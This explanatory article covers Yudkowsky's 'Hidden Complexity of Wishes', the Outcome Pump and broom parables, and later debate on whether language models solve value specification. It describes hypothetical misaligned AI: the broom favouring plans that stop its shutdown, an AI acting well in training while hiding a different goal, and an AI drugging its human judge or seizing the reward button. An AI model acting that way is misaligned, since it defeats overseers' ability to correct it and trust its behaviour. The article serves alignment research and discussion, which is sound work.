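# The Hidden Complexity of Wishes and the Case for Safe, Limited Genies

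## What do genies and wishes have to do with artificial intelligence?

In writing on AI safety, a wish is a stated goal given to a powerful system, which then chooses how to reach it. The word comes from folklore, where a genie grants exactly what the wisher asked for and the wisher regrets it. The American AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), argued that no wish is safe unless the genie shares all of the wisher's values. From about 2015, he and others asked whether a more limited genie could be safe while sharing far fewer of them. If the 2007 argument holds without exception, nobody can safely give a powerful AI even a small job until someone works out how to put all of human morality into a machine.

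Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up AI development. He then began to worry about superintelligent systems, meaning systems smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, and from 2005 the institute concentrated on the risks. Since 2013 it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. The argument about wishes mainly concerns the problem of specifying goals.

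MIRI has since moved most of its effort from technical research to policy and public communication. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported in April that Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, favours stopping the development of advanced AI altogether.

The 2007 essay first appeared on the group blog Overcoming Bias and is now on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky started in 2009. His later writings on limited genies appeared mostly on Arbital, a website of short reference entries, some with long disagreements in the comments. These writings are closer to working notes than to finished papers.

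### The broom and the cauldron

In Goethe's poem *Der Zauberlehrling* (1797), an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, using an incantation he learned from his master. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026) retells how the broom collects water without limit and the apprentice's panicked orders to stop have no effect. Walt Disney's film *Fantasia* (1940) cast Mickey Mouse as the apprentice and gave him a cauldron to fill. Soares thinks this is a much better picture of AI going wrong than the *Terminator* films. He told the magazine Nautilus that the trouble with the broom, which never rebels or acquires a will of its own, is that it does its task "all too well".

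In a talk at Google, which he published in 2017 as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares went through the story as if Mickey had written a computer program for the broom to run. Mickey begins with a rule for scoring results:

$$U_{\text{broom}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty} \end{cases}$$

This is a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that count as better. Next, Mickey writes code that takes an action the broom could perform, predicts the possible outcomes, and calculates the action's expected utility. This is the average score of those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Because the only scores are 1 and 0, an action's expected utility is the probability that the cauldron ends up full. Finally, Mickey writes code that searches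 many actions and picks one with a high expected utility. Searching for an option that scores high on some measure is called optimization. In mathematics, "argmax" means the option with the highest score. Soares writes this step as "sorta-argmax" because no real machine has time to check every option.

That is all the program does, and it is enough to make the broom a genie in the folklore sense, because the program has a stated goal and a way of finding plans that achieve it. The program doesn't include Mickey's reasons for wanting a full cauldron.

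Two things then go wrong. First, Mickey cares about much more than the cauldron. Soares suggests that Mickey's own utility function might give 1 for a full cauldron, minus 10 for a flooded workshop, plus 0.2 if what happens is funny, minus 1,000,000 if someone dies, "and a whole lot more". The program includes only the first of these terms.

The second is harder to see, because filling one cauldron looks like a modest job and the utility function can never go above 1, with nothing extra for each bucket. But the program maximizes expected utility, and the probability that the cauldron is full can nearly always go a little higher. Even at 99.9%, the cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. So the broom keeps fetching water for as long as it has any resources left.

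An example with invented numbers shows how the two faults combine. Suppose fifty more buckets would raise the probability of a full cauldron from 0.999 to 0.9999 but would certainly flood the workshop. The program chooses the extra buckets because they raise expected utility by 0.0009 under the broom's utility function, even though they lower it by nearly 10 under Mickey's.

The flood is a side effect, a change that a system causes while pursuing its goal but that isn't part of the goal. Side effects can be good, neutral or bad. To explain the bad ones, Soares uses a general account from Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. If the state of the world consists of *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, an optimizer will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. The program's objective depends on the water level in the cauldron but not on the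 dryness of the floor, so it will give up any amount of dryness for the smallest gain in the level. An optimizer won't always push the other variables to extremes, since a variable that has no bearing on the goal may well stay where it was. The danger lies in the variables that the optimizer can sacrifice to make progress on its goal.

In the film, Mickey tries to stop the broom and fails. Soares considers this realistic too, at least for a system that models its surroundings well enough. The cauldron is less likely to end up full if someone switches the broom off, so plans that prevent this score higher. The search finds these plans for the same reason it finds the extra buckets, and the system doesn't need anything like a fear of death.

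The comparison applies to a system only to the extent that the system searches among plans and scores them. A two-line utility function is also a simplification, and Soares expects that in practice people will have to build systems that learn what humans value, since nobody could code it by hand. Still, the story of the broom shows two ways to attempt a repair. One could complete the utility function so that it contains everything Mickey cares about, or leave it incomplete and change how the broom does its job so that the omissions do less damage.

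### How long is a full description of what people want?

How hard it would be to complete the utility function depends on how much there is to put in. Yudkowsky measures this by descriptive complexity, which mathematicians call Kolmogorov complexity: the length of the shortest full description of a thing. To make "description" exact, they take it to be a computer program that prints the thing and then halts. In symbols,

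$$K(x) = \min \{\, |p| : p \text{ prints } x \,\}$$

where $|p|$ is the length of the program *p* in bits. A row of a million ones has a low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since there is no pattern for a shorter program to exploit. The choice of programming language matters little, because switching from one to another changes the result by at most a fixed amount, whatever *x* is. The idea grew out of work in the 1960s on prediction, including Ray Solomonoff's attempt to say formally how a machine should learn from whatever it observes.

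The complexity of a person's values is the length of the shortest program that would reproduce every judgment the person would make about which outcomes are better than others. Yudkowsky says this length is finite, because a human brain is finite, but large. The program can exploit any regularity in the judgments, so it could be much shorter than a list of all possible outcomes with a verdict on each. If everything people care about came down to happiness, for example, the program might be fairly short. Yudkowsky denies that what people care about comes down to happiness, reproductive success, or any other single thing.

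No one has measured this complexity, and no one could measure it exactly, because there is no general procedure for computing Kolmogorov complexity. Calling it "large" is a judgment based on examples of how many different things turn out to matter. In Soares's example, the broom's function takes two lines, while Mickey's is still unfinished after five.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In the 2007 essay, a genie is anything that grants wishes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the word more narrowly in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the prospects and dangers of machines that outthink people, and later literature mostly follows him. His genie carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next. He distinguished it from an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and a sovereign, which has an "open-ended mandate" to act in the world in pursuit of broad and possibly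 very long-range objectives. A pocket calculator is an oracle for a very small range of questions. Even an AI that held down an office job on its own initiative would count as a sovereign, as Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 15*, written for an online reading group on the book.

The types differ mainly in how much ongoing control people have over what the system does. A genie returns to a human after every command, while a sovereign need not return at all. Bostrom points out that the line between the two is fine. A genie given the single command "make the world as good as possible" would effectively be a sovereign. Each type could also more or less do the work of the others. For example, a person with a good enough oracle could ask it for blueprints and build from them.

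Bostrom thinks it is less obvious than it may seem that the oracle is the safest of them and the sovereign the most dangerous. A genie does what its commander tells it, so a great deal depends on the commander, who may be a single person.

### Two claims that seem to conflict

In 2007, Yudkowsky wrote, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He argued for this with the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies, without understanding or caring about anything else. His claim implies that any of Mickey's values might matter to some way the broom could fill the cauldron, and that Mickey cannot tell in advance which ones will. A safe wish would have to include them all, so its description would be about as long as a description of everything he values, however small the job. Yudkowsky allowed an exception for genies that "aren't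 very powerful or intelligent", which are safe enough because they cannot do much.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* makes the later claim. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that is capable at many kinds of work. A task-directed AGI, which the entry equates with Bostrom's genie, carries out human orders that are each limited in scope. The entry's example is "cure cancer", which the AI must do without killing the patients or causing other side effects. According to the entry, telling an AI what that involves would still be difficult, but it "might be simpler" than fully describing everything people value. The hope is that settling for such a genie instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

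The 2007 claim implies that a safe order to cure cancer takes as long to describe as all of human morality, but the later claim implies that there may be a much shorter description that is also safe. The exception for weak genies does not remove this conflict, because an AI that can cure cancer is not weak.

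## What did the 2007 essay argue, and does the argument go through?

In Yudkowsky's essay, a fire has trapped an elderly woman in a building. Her child uses a wheelchair and can't go in after her, and nobody else is within earshot. But the child owns an Outcome Pump, a pocket device containing a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. For example, if the user connects the pump to a coin and specifies heads, the coin lands heads when flipped.

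The pump has no mind and can't take instructions in English, so the user has to describe the rescue in terms that its scanners can measure. The user holds up a photo of the mother's head and shoulders, and the pump's software matches it to a figure in the building and adds the rest of her body. The user then sets the goal using the mother's distance from the centre of the building, so that time is less likely to reset the farther away she gets.

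The user presses Enter and looks around for a fire engine. The gas main under the building explodes, and the blast hurls the mother's body into the air, rapidly increasing its distance from the building's centre. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Pressing it almost certainly resets time, so the pump should rarely produce a future that upsets the user enough to press it. The user reaches for the button, but a burning beam crushes the user first.

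The explosion moves the mother far from the centre, and the beam keeps the user from pressing the button. Neither event is a malfunction, because a future with both scores very well under the rule the user entered.

### How the pump selects a future

Suppose that, with the pump switched off, a future *x* would happen with probability $p(x)$. This is its prior probability. The user's settings give the same future a reset probability $r(x)$. On each run, *x* comes up with probability $p(x)$ and then survives with probability $1 - r(x)$. If a run ends in a reset, everything starts again. Let *R* be the overall chance that a run ends in a reset. The chance that *x* is the future that finally survives is then a sum over the first run, the second run and so on:

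$$P(x) = p(x)\,(1 - r(x))\,(1 + R + R^2 + \dots) = \frac{p(x)\,(1 - r(x))}{1 - R}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the same for every future, so only the top matters when comparing them. Call it the weight of the future:

$$w(x) = p(x)\,(1 - r(x))$$

The odds between two futures are the ratio of their weights. In Yudkowsky's example, a coin flip has a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails. Heads has a weight of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and tails 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, so the odds shift from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails, as he says.

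His other example is a mysterious machine that pays out money. The user wants as much as possible but doesn't know the most the machine can pay. A payment of 10 dollars gets a reset probability of 99.999999%, and a payment of 100 dollars gets 99.99999%. The survival probabilities are therefore 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, so the larger payment is ten times more likely to survive. The probabilities start this low to leave room for higher ones at larger payments. If every tenfold increase in the payment makes survival ten times more likely, survival becomes certain at a billion dollars.

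The result also depends on the prior probability of each payment. If the prior probability of a 100-dollar payment were a thousandth that of a 10-dollar payment, the smaller payment would still be 100 times as likely under these settings. The pump delivers the biggest payments only if the chance of survival rises faster than the prior probability falls as the payment grows.

The pump also can't produce outcomes that are too unlikely, because the time machine breaks down first. A breakdown is in effect another possible future, weighted only by its own probability because the broken machine can't reset it. A more reliable pump can therefore bring about less likely futures, and in this sense it is a more powerful genie.

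### Rescue or explosion?

The essay gives no numbers for the fire, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the mother could get out in two ways. Firefighters could carry her to a point 30 metres from the centre, with a prior probability of 1 in 100, or the gas main could explode and throw her 100 metres, with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000,000. Only the ratio between weights matters, so the table sets the chance that the future is kept to 1 if she ends up 30 metres away.

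| Goal given to the pump | Weight of rescue | Weight of explosion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is outside, at any distance | 0.01 | 0.000001 | Rescue wins 10,000 to 1 |
| Survival doubles every 10 metres | 0.01 | 0.000128 | Rescue wins about 78 to 1 |
| Survival rises tenfold every 10 metres | 0.01 | 10 | Explosion wins 1,000 to 1 |

The explosion takes her 70 metres farther than the rescue does, so the tenfold rule multiplies its odds relative to the rescue by ten million. This more than makes up for its being 10,000 times less likely to begin with. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue once survival rises by a factor of more than about 3.7 for every 10 metres. Yudkowsky says that the reset probability falls with distance but not how fast, so we can't tell from his story which row of the table applies.

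The same calculation can include the Regret Button. Suppose that in one explosion out of every thousand, a fallen beam or something similar stops the user from pressing it. The button then eliminates nearly all of the other 999, which cuts the explosion's weight by a factor of a thousand and brings the odds in the last row down to even. This is a real improvement, but in the explosions that remain, the user is dead or helpless. And if a blast that threw the mother another 30 metres had the same prior probability, the odds would return to 1,000 to 1.

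### Why doesn't patching the wish work?

The obvious repair is to forbid explosions by setting the pump to reset time whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume. In Yudkowsky's story, the mother then falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He then imitates the Open-Source Wish Project, a collective attempt to write wishes without loopholes. His parody asks for the mother to be outside the building, but not as a result of an explosion, the walls crumbling so that the building no longer has boundaries, or a rescue worker removing her body after the fire.

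The user writes each patch by imagining a future, seeing something bad in it and forbidding the event that led there. The user's brain has no stored rule against blowing up a burning building with one's mother inside. The user works out that this would be bad from the things they care about. The patches record these results one by one but leave out whatever produced them. Yudkowsky compares this to programming a computer to add by entering one sum after another. A table of sums for every pair of whole numbers below 1,000 would need a million entries and still wouldn't include 1,000 plus 1, which a short rule for carrying digits can handle.

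A better patch would specify the outcome. "My mother is alive an hour later" rules out the explosion, the broken neck and the removal of the body, along with many other deaths the user never thought of. Yudkowsky agrees that the user wanted the mother to live and mistakenly asked for distance, but he denies that her life is all the user wanted. A rescue that leaves her badly burned is worse than one that leaves her unhurt. It is better for a firefighter to lead her out than for a giant purple monster to seize her and leave her traumatized. Saving her is worth the family dog's life, though it would be better to save both. Yudkowsky also asks whether saving her would be worth the life of a convicted murderer, or every existing copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G minor.

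These omissions differ greatly in importance. A pump that saved the mother but caused the dog's death would still have done something wonderful. A commenter on the essay made a similar point about a wish for long life. A genie might not know whether the wisher prefers 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death or 201 years with a 21% chance, but the wisher would hardly mind a mistake. The genie could easily guess, however, that the wisher would strongly object to being turned into a fungal colony.

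A wish can be imprecise about close calls, but leaving out something important is far more dangerous. A wish for the mother to be "alive and uninjured" covers only her, so it would allow a future in which she walks out unharmed but the fire spreads and kills ten neighbours.

### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky sorts genies into three kinds. A person can safely say to the first kind, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". No wish is safe with the second kind, which includes the Outcome Pump. The third kind isn't very powerful or intelligent. Even the safe wish is unnecessary, because a genie that shares all the wisher's criteria for judging outcomes would already do what the wisher should have asked for.

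The reasoning behind his claim that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality comes to four premises:

1. A powerful genie can reach a stated goal by a vast number of paths.
2. The wisher cannot foresee all of these paths.
3. Judging whether a path is acceptable takes the wisher's values, and the wisher can't predict which values a path will involve.
4. The wisher's values, taken together, have no short description.

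If all four are true, it seems that a safe wish has to include every value the wisher has, and so can't be short.

The claim about the number of paths is hard to dispute if the genie is powerful. Yudkowsky points out that a nuclear weapon would move the mother farther from the building than a gas explosion would, and that a more powerful genie could fling her out of the Solar System.

Yudkowsky supports the claim that people can't foresee the paths with an example from biology. Some early biologists believed that if natural selection favoured groups with small populations, individuals would evolve to restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed this kind of selection in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, especially of immature females. In hindsight this is easy to explain, since cannibals leave more offspring than individuals who voluntarily hold back. Yudkowsky thinks the biologists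 never considered this solution because it was so ugly, just as a person asked to help the mother would never consider blowing up the building. This is only one case, and his explanation of the mistake is a guess about the biologists' thinking, but it does show that specialists can overlook a path that selection readily takes.

Ordinary plans go wrong in this way too. Another reader described young merchants who wanted to revive their shopping district. Over several years they obtained federal money, better lighting, landscaping and a fountain. Then their landlords raised the rents and the merchants had to leave. The reader added that he would still hope to use the pump if his mother were otherwise certain to burn, because it would at least offer a chance of a good outcome. That choice is reasonable and consistent with the essay, since a wish can be worth the gamble without being safe. Someone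 replied that the gamble looks much worse when the genie is a highly capable AI and the possible losses are almost unlimited.

A wish doesn't have to be long just because there are too many paths to foresee. Yudkowsky compares the wisher to a chess programmer who can't write down a move for every possible position. But the programmer can state the rule for checkmate in a few lines, and that rule correctly identifies a win even in games nobody has played. A short wish would be just as reliable if there were an equally short rule for identifying a good outcome. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that human values have no short description.

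That premise rests on examples such as the dog and the fugue. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky said the essay is about the complexity of human values, not about limits on what an AI could understand. The examples make it hard to believe that human values have a very short description, but they can't show how long the description would have to be or how much of it a particular task requires.

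Some readers looked for a short wish that would cover all these values without listing them. One asked whether a person could wish for an unsafe genie to behave like a safe one. The reply was that anyone who could define "safe" rigorously enough would already have solved the problem. Another proposed wishing for a genie that shares the wisher's criteria. But a genie could fulfil that wish by changing the wisher's criteria to match its own or, as someone suggested, by killing the wisher and handing back any inanimate object. In any case, the Outcome Pump needs a condition that its sensors can check, so it could not act on "what I should wish for".

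### Would an ordinary pump really blow up the building?

Even if many of the possible paths are terrible, the argument works only if the genie is likely to take one of them. The four premises leave out this assumption, and readers on LessWrong have challenged the essay on this point.

One reader objected that people get rescued from burning buildings far more often than buildings explode and hurl people out. The pump starts from these ordinary probabilities, so it will cause an explosion only if the goal very strongly favours one. The reader compared two settings. In the first, time resets with probability 0.999999 unless the mother is more than 100 metres away five seconds from now. No fire crew can manage that, so something bizarre may well happen. In the second, time resets with probability 0.999 unless she is more than 100 metres away in twenty minutes, which probably saves her. The reader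 concluded that only wishes for very improbable things are unsafe.

The formula for weights supports much of this. Suppose again that the explosion has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000,000 and carries her just past the 100-metre line. Under the five-second setting, a future in which she stays inside is kept one time in a million, so the explosion and her staying inside are about equally likely. Now suppose that a crew has a 1 in 100 chance of getting her 100 metres away within twenty minutes. Under the twenty-minute setting, the rescue has a weight of 0.01, while all the futures in which she doesn't get that far have a combined weight of about 0.001. The odds that she gets out are roughly 10 to 1, and an explosion is 10,000 times less likely than a rescue.

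This setting also comes with a guarantee. Every future survives with a probability of at least 0.001, so the bottom of the fraction in the formula for $P(x)$ can't be smaller than that. The pump therefore can't make any future more than 1,000 times as likely as it was before, including futures that nobody has thought of. (Quantilizers, a later design for limiting how hard an AI optimizes, apply a similar idea.)

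Another reader suggested a limit that requires even less description. The user wishes to press a button marked "I am satisfied", and resolves to press it when the mother is safe or when a die comes up six several times in a row. The probability of five sixes in a row is 1 in 7,776. If every other way of getting the button pressed were much less likely than that, the die would almost certainly come up sixes. The reader admitted that the pump might instead make the user's finger twitch or cause a stroke, and proposed adding a password and medical monitors.

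Several readers defended the essay. One pointed out that the Open-Source Wish Project assumes a malicious genie, which looks for loopholes on purpose. But the Outcome Pump has no purposes, and this reader later accepted that the essay does specify how it works. A stronger reply concerned the source of the pump's probabilities. If physics were deterministic, every reset would produce the same future. Any differences would have to come from something like quantum randomness, which may have very little effect on large events within a few minutes. To get the mother out, the pump might then have to rely on extremely improbable movements of particles, and the least improbable might be a little local heating that sets off a chain reaction and causes an explosion.

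Others thought it would take less to nudge a firefighter's brain, since neurons are small, or to corrupt the pump's sensors. The reader who favoured the explosion admitted he couldn't prove it. Another reader noticed that the essay allows for aliens who happen to arrive at the right moment, and who must have set out long before the user pressed Enter. Because that doesn't fit the quantum account, this reader decided the pump was magic.

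The disagreement over physics can't be settled because the device is imaginary, but one critic drew a useful lesson from it. If a machine draws its futures from a strange, inhuman distribution and produces strange results, the fault may lie in the machine rather than the wish. The reply was that physics itself is such a distribution. For an AI, the corresponding question is which plans it tends to come up with before the goal rules any out. A short wish may be fairly safe if these are mostly plans that a decent person might think of, but the essay's argument assumes that they are not.

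The objection has a serious limit, however, because the most ordinary way of meeting a condition can still be terrible. Suppose the user asks only for the mother to be outside, with no deadline. If there is a 90% chance that she dies and a crew carries out her body the next day, and a 1% chance that she is rescued, the pump is 90 times as likely to produce the first outcome as the second. The twenty-minute deadline prevents this, but the user has to know to add it.

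The problem is worse for ambitious wishes. Suppose someone wishes that nobody will have cancer ten years from now. If the prior probability of a cure that reaches everyone by then is 1 in a billion, and the prior probability of human extinction is 1 in 10,000 (both invented numbers), extinction is 100,000 times more likely to be the way the wish comes true. This happens even though the goal is a yes-or-no condition that doesn't reward extremes. So even if the objection is right that only wishes for improbable things are unsafe, those wishes include much of what people would want a powerful genie for.

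### All values, or only those the task could touch?

The argument also has another gap. Even if a wisher can't predict which values a path will involve, it doesn't follow that the path could involve any value at all. Someone who can't predict the weather in Lisbon in May should pack for both rain and sun, but not for snow.

The premises support the claim that a safe wish must cover every value that could be affected by a path the genie might actually take. Firefighters rescuing a woman from a house cannot destroy every copy of Bach's fugue, so a wish that could lead only to ordinary rescues could safely leave the fugue out. A genie able to throw people out of the Solar System might destroy every copy in the process, so a wish made to it would have to cover the fugue. If the genie has enough power and no restraint, a safe wish may well have to cover every value.

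Yudkowsky himself comes close to saying that the problem grows with the scope of the task. He writes that the wisher can't tell in advance which values will matter, "especially" when the wish is longer-term or wider-range than rescuing one's mother. Yet he concludes that no wish made to a powerful genie is safe unless it includes an entire human morality, whatever the wish's scope.

The pump with the 0.999 setting shows how a wish might need to specify less. Suppose that all the futures in which the fugue disappears have a combined prior probability of 1 in a billion. The pump can raise this to at most 1 in a million, so the user could leave the fugue out of the wish and know the maximum risk of losing it. But the risk could be higher if the prior estimate is too low, and that estimate has to include futures the user has never imagined. The same setting also makes the pump less useful, because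 it would more likely than not fail at any task that had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening anyway.

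## Is the argument about what an AI understands or about what it wants?

If you ask a recent language model whether blowing up a burning building is a good way to get someone's mother out, the answer will be no. Developers train these programs on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to follow instructions, without typing in a list of everything people value. Some readers think this refutes the 2007 essay, because one English sentence now seems to do what the essay said required an entire human morality. Others reply that the essay never denied that a machine could understand such things, and that the danger lies in what the machine is trying to achieve.

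### The genie that knows

The second view is older than today's language models. In September 2013 Rob Bensinger of MIRI posted *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, a follow-up to the 2007 essay. He was answering critics such as Richard Loosemore, who argued that an AI that couldn't tell "maximize human pleasure" from "put everyone on a dopamine drip" would misunderstand most other things too, so it would never become powerful. Bensinger summarized the critics as saying that an AI that doesn't understand the order to be friendly is too stupid to hurt anyone, and that if it does understand, we only need to give the order.

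Bensinger answered that an AI can understand what people want without having any goal that depends on it. Suppose Mickey's broom could predict exactly what Mickey will shout when the workshop floods. Its utility function would still not include the flood, so the prediction would affect its plans only because Mickey might try to switch the broom off.

Bensinger thought that programming the AI to do what its makers mean was not an easy fix, because they have to write its first version, which he called the seed, before it is clever enough to understand them. They might tell it to adopt better values once it understands what "friendly" means, but they would have to code that instruction too, using whatever signs of friendliness they could think of. If they got the signs wrong, the grown AI would know about the mistake but have no reason to correct it.

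This part of the argument doesn't apply well to language models. They acquire most of their understanding from text before developers train them to be helpful, so developers can use that understanding when shaping the models' behaviour. This removes one of Bensinger's reasons for expecting the shaping to fail, though it doesn't prove that the shaping works.

### What did Barnett claim?

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought that the debate over whether an AI knows or cares about human values had overlooked what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is how to get a function that takes an outcome and returns how good it is. He stressed that he agreed MIRI never expected AIs to fail to understand human values. He also didn't claim that GPT-4, the OpenAI model he had in mind, cared about people. People must be able to use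 the function and see its outputs, whereas an AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent.

So there are three separate abilities in play:

| Ability | What it would mean in the fire |
|---|---|
| Predicting human judgments | The AI can work out that the user would hate the explosion |
| Stating them | Anyone can describe the explosion to the AI and get back a reliable verdict that it is bad |
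| Acting on them | The AI rejects the explosion when it chooses a plan |

Barnett argued that GPT-4 was well on the way to stating human judgments at about the level of an ordinary person. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a model that handles images as well as text whether an outcome is good, and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". His evidence was that, in ordinary use, GPT-4 generally gave sensible answers to ethical questions and did what he meant instead of what he had literally typed. He did not measure this, though he offered to bet on it.

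He also argued that MIRI had expected such a function to be hard to get, and that its researchers should now be somewhat more optimistic. Arbital listed the complexity of human values as a central difficulty of value identification. In the talk about the broom, Soares said the critical work was designing a process that learns values and connecting the AI's search to the result. He would have had little reason to mention the learning process if only the connection had seemed hard. Soares also warned in *The Value Learning Problem* that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor".

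The record is mixed. MIRI's 2017 research agenda called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions in a form a machine could read, but proposed that AIs learn them from data instead, which is roughly what language models did. But Soares had also written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", and Barnett could fairly say that this part had gone better than expected.

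### A short wish after all?

Barnett's claim bears directly on the premise that human values have no short description. Yudkowsky's measure of their length assumes a program that starts from scratch, but someone who already has a language model needn't. If *V* stands for a person's values and *M* for the model, the length that matters is the conditional complexity:

$$K(V \mid M) = \min \{\, |p| : p \text{ prints } V \text{ when given } M \,\}$$

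A reader described the program *p* as calling GPT and asking it what's good, and Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary of his side. The values are as complicated as ever, but most of the complexity is now in the model *M*, which learned it from text. The short program works only to the extent that the model's answers match *V*. Where they don't, it prints something that only resembles *V*.

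Another reader objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it would make a superintelligent AI safe. The reply was that a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the AI's own reasoning. This resolves the problems of speed and context but doesn't explain why the rest of the AI would follow the advice.

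There was also a more technical objection. As a model of the world improves, every goal becomes easier to specify with its help, including the bad ones. If training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the training data, a lower $K(V \mid M)$ helps only if it falls relative to the complexity of the rival goals. A developer who can point to human values in twenty bits has gained little if "do whatever earns approval" takes ten. (The numbers are invented.)

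### Why did MIRI's researchers disagree?

Yudkowsky replied that he had always separated what an AI can predict from what it prefers, and that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting which outcomes people approve of. In his view, the complexity of wishes matters because people must get all of it into the AI's preferences, and nobody knows how to do that reliably even for something simple. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need them, but the lack of them was never the obstacle to building it.

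Barnett rightly complained that this answered a claim he hadn't made. But Yudkowsky's objection also applies to Barnett's actual claim, since a function that outputs human judgments isn't yet a system that acts on them.

Bensinger thought preferences were harder to instil than knowledge because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. A mistake in its reasoning about people will probably spoil its reasoning about chemistry or economics too, but caring less about people needn't make it any worse at astrophysics. An objector pointed out that developers decide what training rewards, so they can also use training to penalise bad behaviour.

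Bensinger answered with the example of an AI whose developers want it to fill the universe with diamond. It ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi, but believes it will eventually calculate more of them if it makes diamonds for now. It therefore behaves in training just as an AI that wanted diamonds would, so the training has nothing to correct. The example shows that good behaviour in training isn't enough to establish what an AI wants, though it leaves open how often training would produce such an AI.

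He also held that complexity multiplies the difficulty, but one reader doubted that it adds much to the case for pessimism. If an AI's goals were drawn at random, the chance of hitting a particular goal that takes *N* bits to specify would be about 1 in $2^N$. Even for a 50-bit goal, far simpler than human values, that is roughly 1 in a quadrillion. The pessimism in this case comes from having no control over the AI's goals, and simpler values would hardly help. Complexity could matter more if developers had enough control to instil a simple goal but not a complicated one. The Outcome Pump doesn't show how much control developers have, because its user sets its goal directly.

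Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language before it could match people in general science. Barnett suspects that the expectation that language ability would come late explains much of the old pessimism about specifying goals. If machines came to understand English only just before they became dangerous, there would be no time to use that understanding to make them safe. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised another commenter's line that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

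Soares objected to Barnett's standard, mainly because he thought answering ethical questions was the wrong test. He argued that a model may know what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but a superintelligent AI needs a goal that stays good when the AI pursues it with all its ability. He also said he had predicted around the end of 2021 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. Someone pointed out that GPT-3 had been available since 2020, so this prediction showed little about what he had expected in earlier years.

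Barnett replied that GPT-4 could handle far subtler questions than the flat tyre, and was nearly as good as ordinary people at finding goals worth pursuing. Soares answered that ordinary people can't find such goals directly either, though careful people might do it indirectly, by having the AI work out what they would want after thinking much longer. He expected considerably worse results if the AI instead consulted a language model's imitation of those people, because small flaws in the imitation would compound. Asked for a prediction, he said that a model trained only on text from before 1990 wouldn't come up with such indirect schemes by itself. Testing this prediction would measure originality more than moral judgment, and he admitted that it was only loosely related to the ability in dispute.

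### The note of May 2024

Yudkowsky added a note at the head of "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" complaining that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that MIRI had thought superintelligences would struggle to understand human values. He pointed out that the essay's central example isn't an AI. He said the complexity of values mattered "within a larger argument" about what one would have to get an AI to want.

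Barnett replied in the comments that he objected only to the larger argument, not to the parable. He argued that if developers have a reliable function for rating outcomes, they no longer need to make an AI care about something as complicated as human values. They only need to make it care about that function, which they can connect directly to the AI.

Yudkowsky denied that anyone can connect a function to an AI directly, because the function has to exist physically somewhere. Suppose it is a person who judges the AI's work by pressing a button. An AI that experiments to find out what controls the button will discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett thought people could keep control of the judge and still evaluate the AI's work accurately, partly because checking an answer tends to be easier than producing one. He also expected tools without goals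 of their own to help. Yudkowsky said that these were later ideas and didn't affect the essay's point, which was that a precise physical condition, such as distance from a building, doesn't express what the wisher wants.

They agree on that narrow point, and the note is right that the essay contains no claim about what AIs can't understand. But readers had good reason to connect the essay with the difficulty of specifying goals, since its story is about a user who tries to specify one and fails.

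### How good a judge is a language model?

Barnett's proposal needs a model whose judgments match people's, and economists have begun to compare the two on large personal choices. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a broadly representative sample of Americans on choices between whole lives that differ in such things as income, longevity and working conditions. In one choice, GPT-5.4 leaned towards a life with a good income, marriage and meaningful work, but also stress, a failed adoption and a cancer diagnosis at 79. The alternative began in a poorer but musical family and ended at 73 from meningitis, with no marriage or children.

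This test is much harder than the burning building, since decent people could choose either life. But it still tests how well GPT-5.4 can state human judgments. Agreeing with the sample would not show what GPT-5.4 would do if it were choosing plans that affected those lives.

Single answers can also mislead. A LessWrong reader reran some experiments in which GPT-4o mini, a small and older OpenAI model, chose between pairs of outcomes. In some answers it picked money over human lives, although money ranked last when all the answers were combined. Anyone using such a model as a judge would have to ask it many times and combine the answers, and even that wouldn't remove a mistake it makes consistently.

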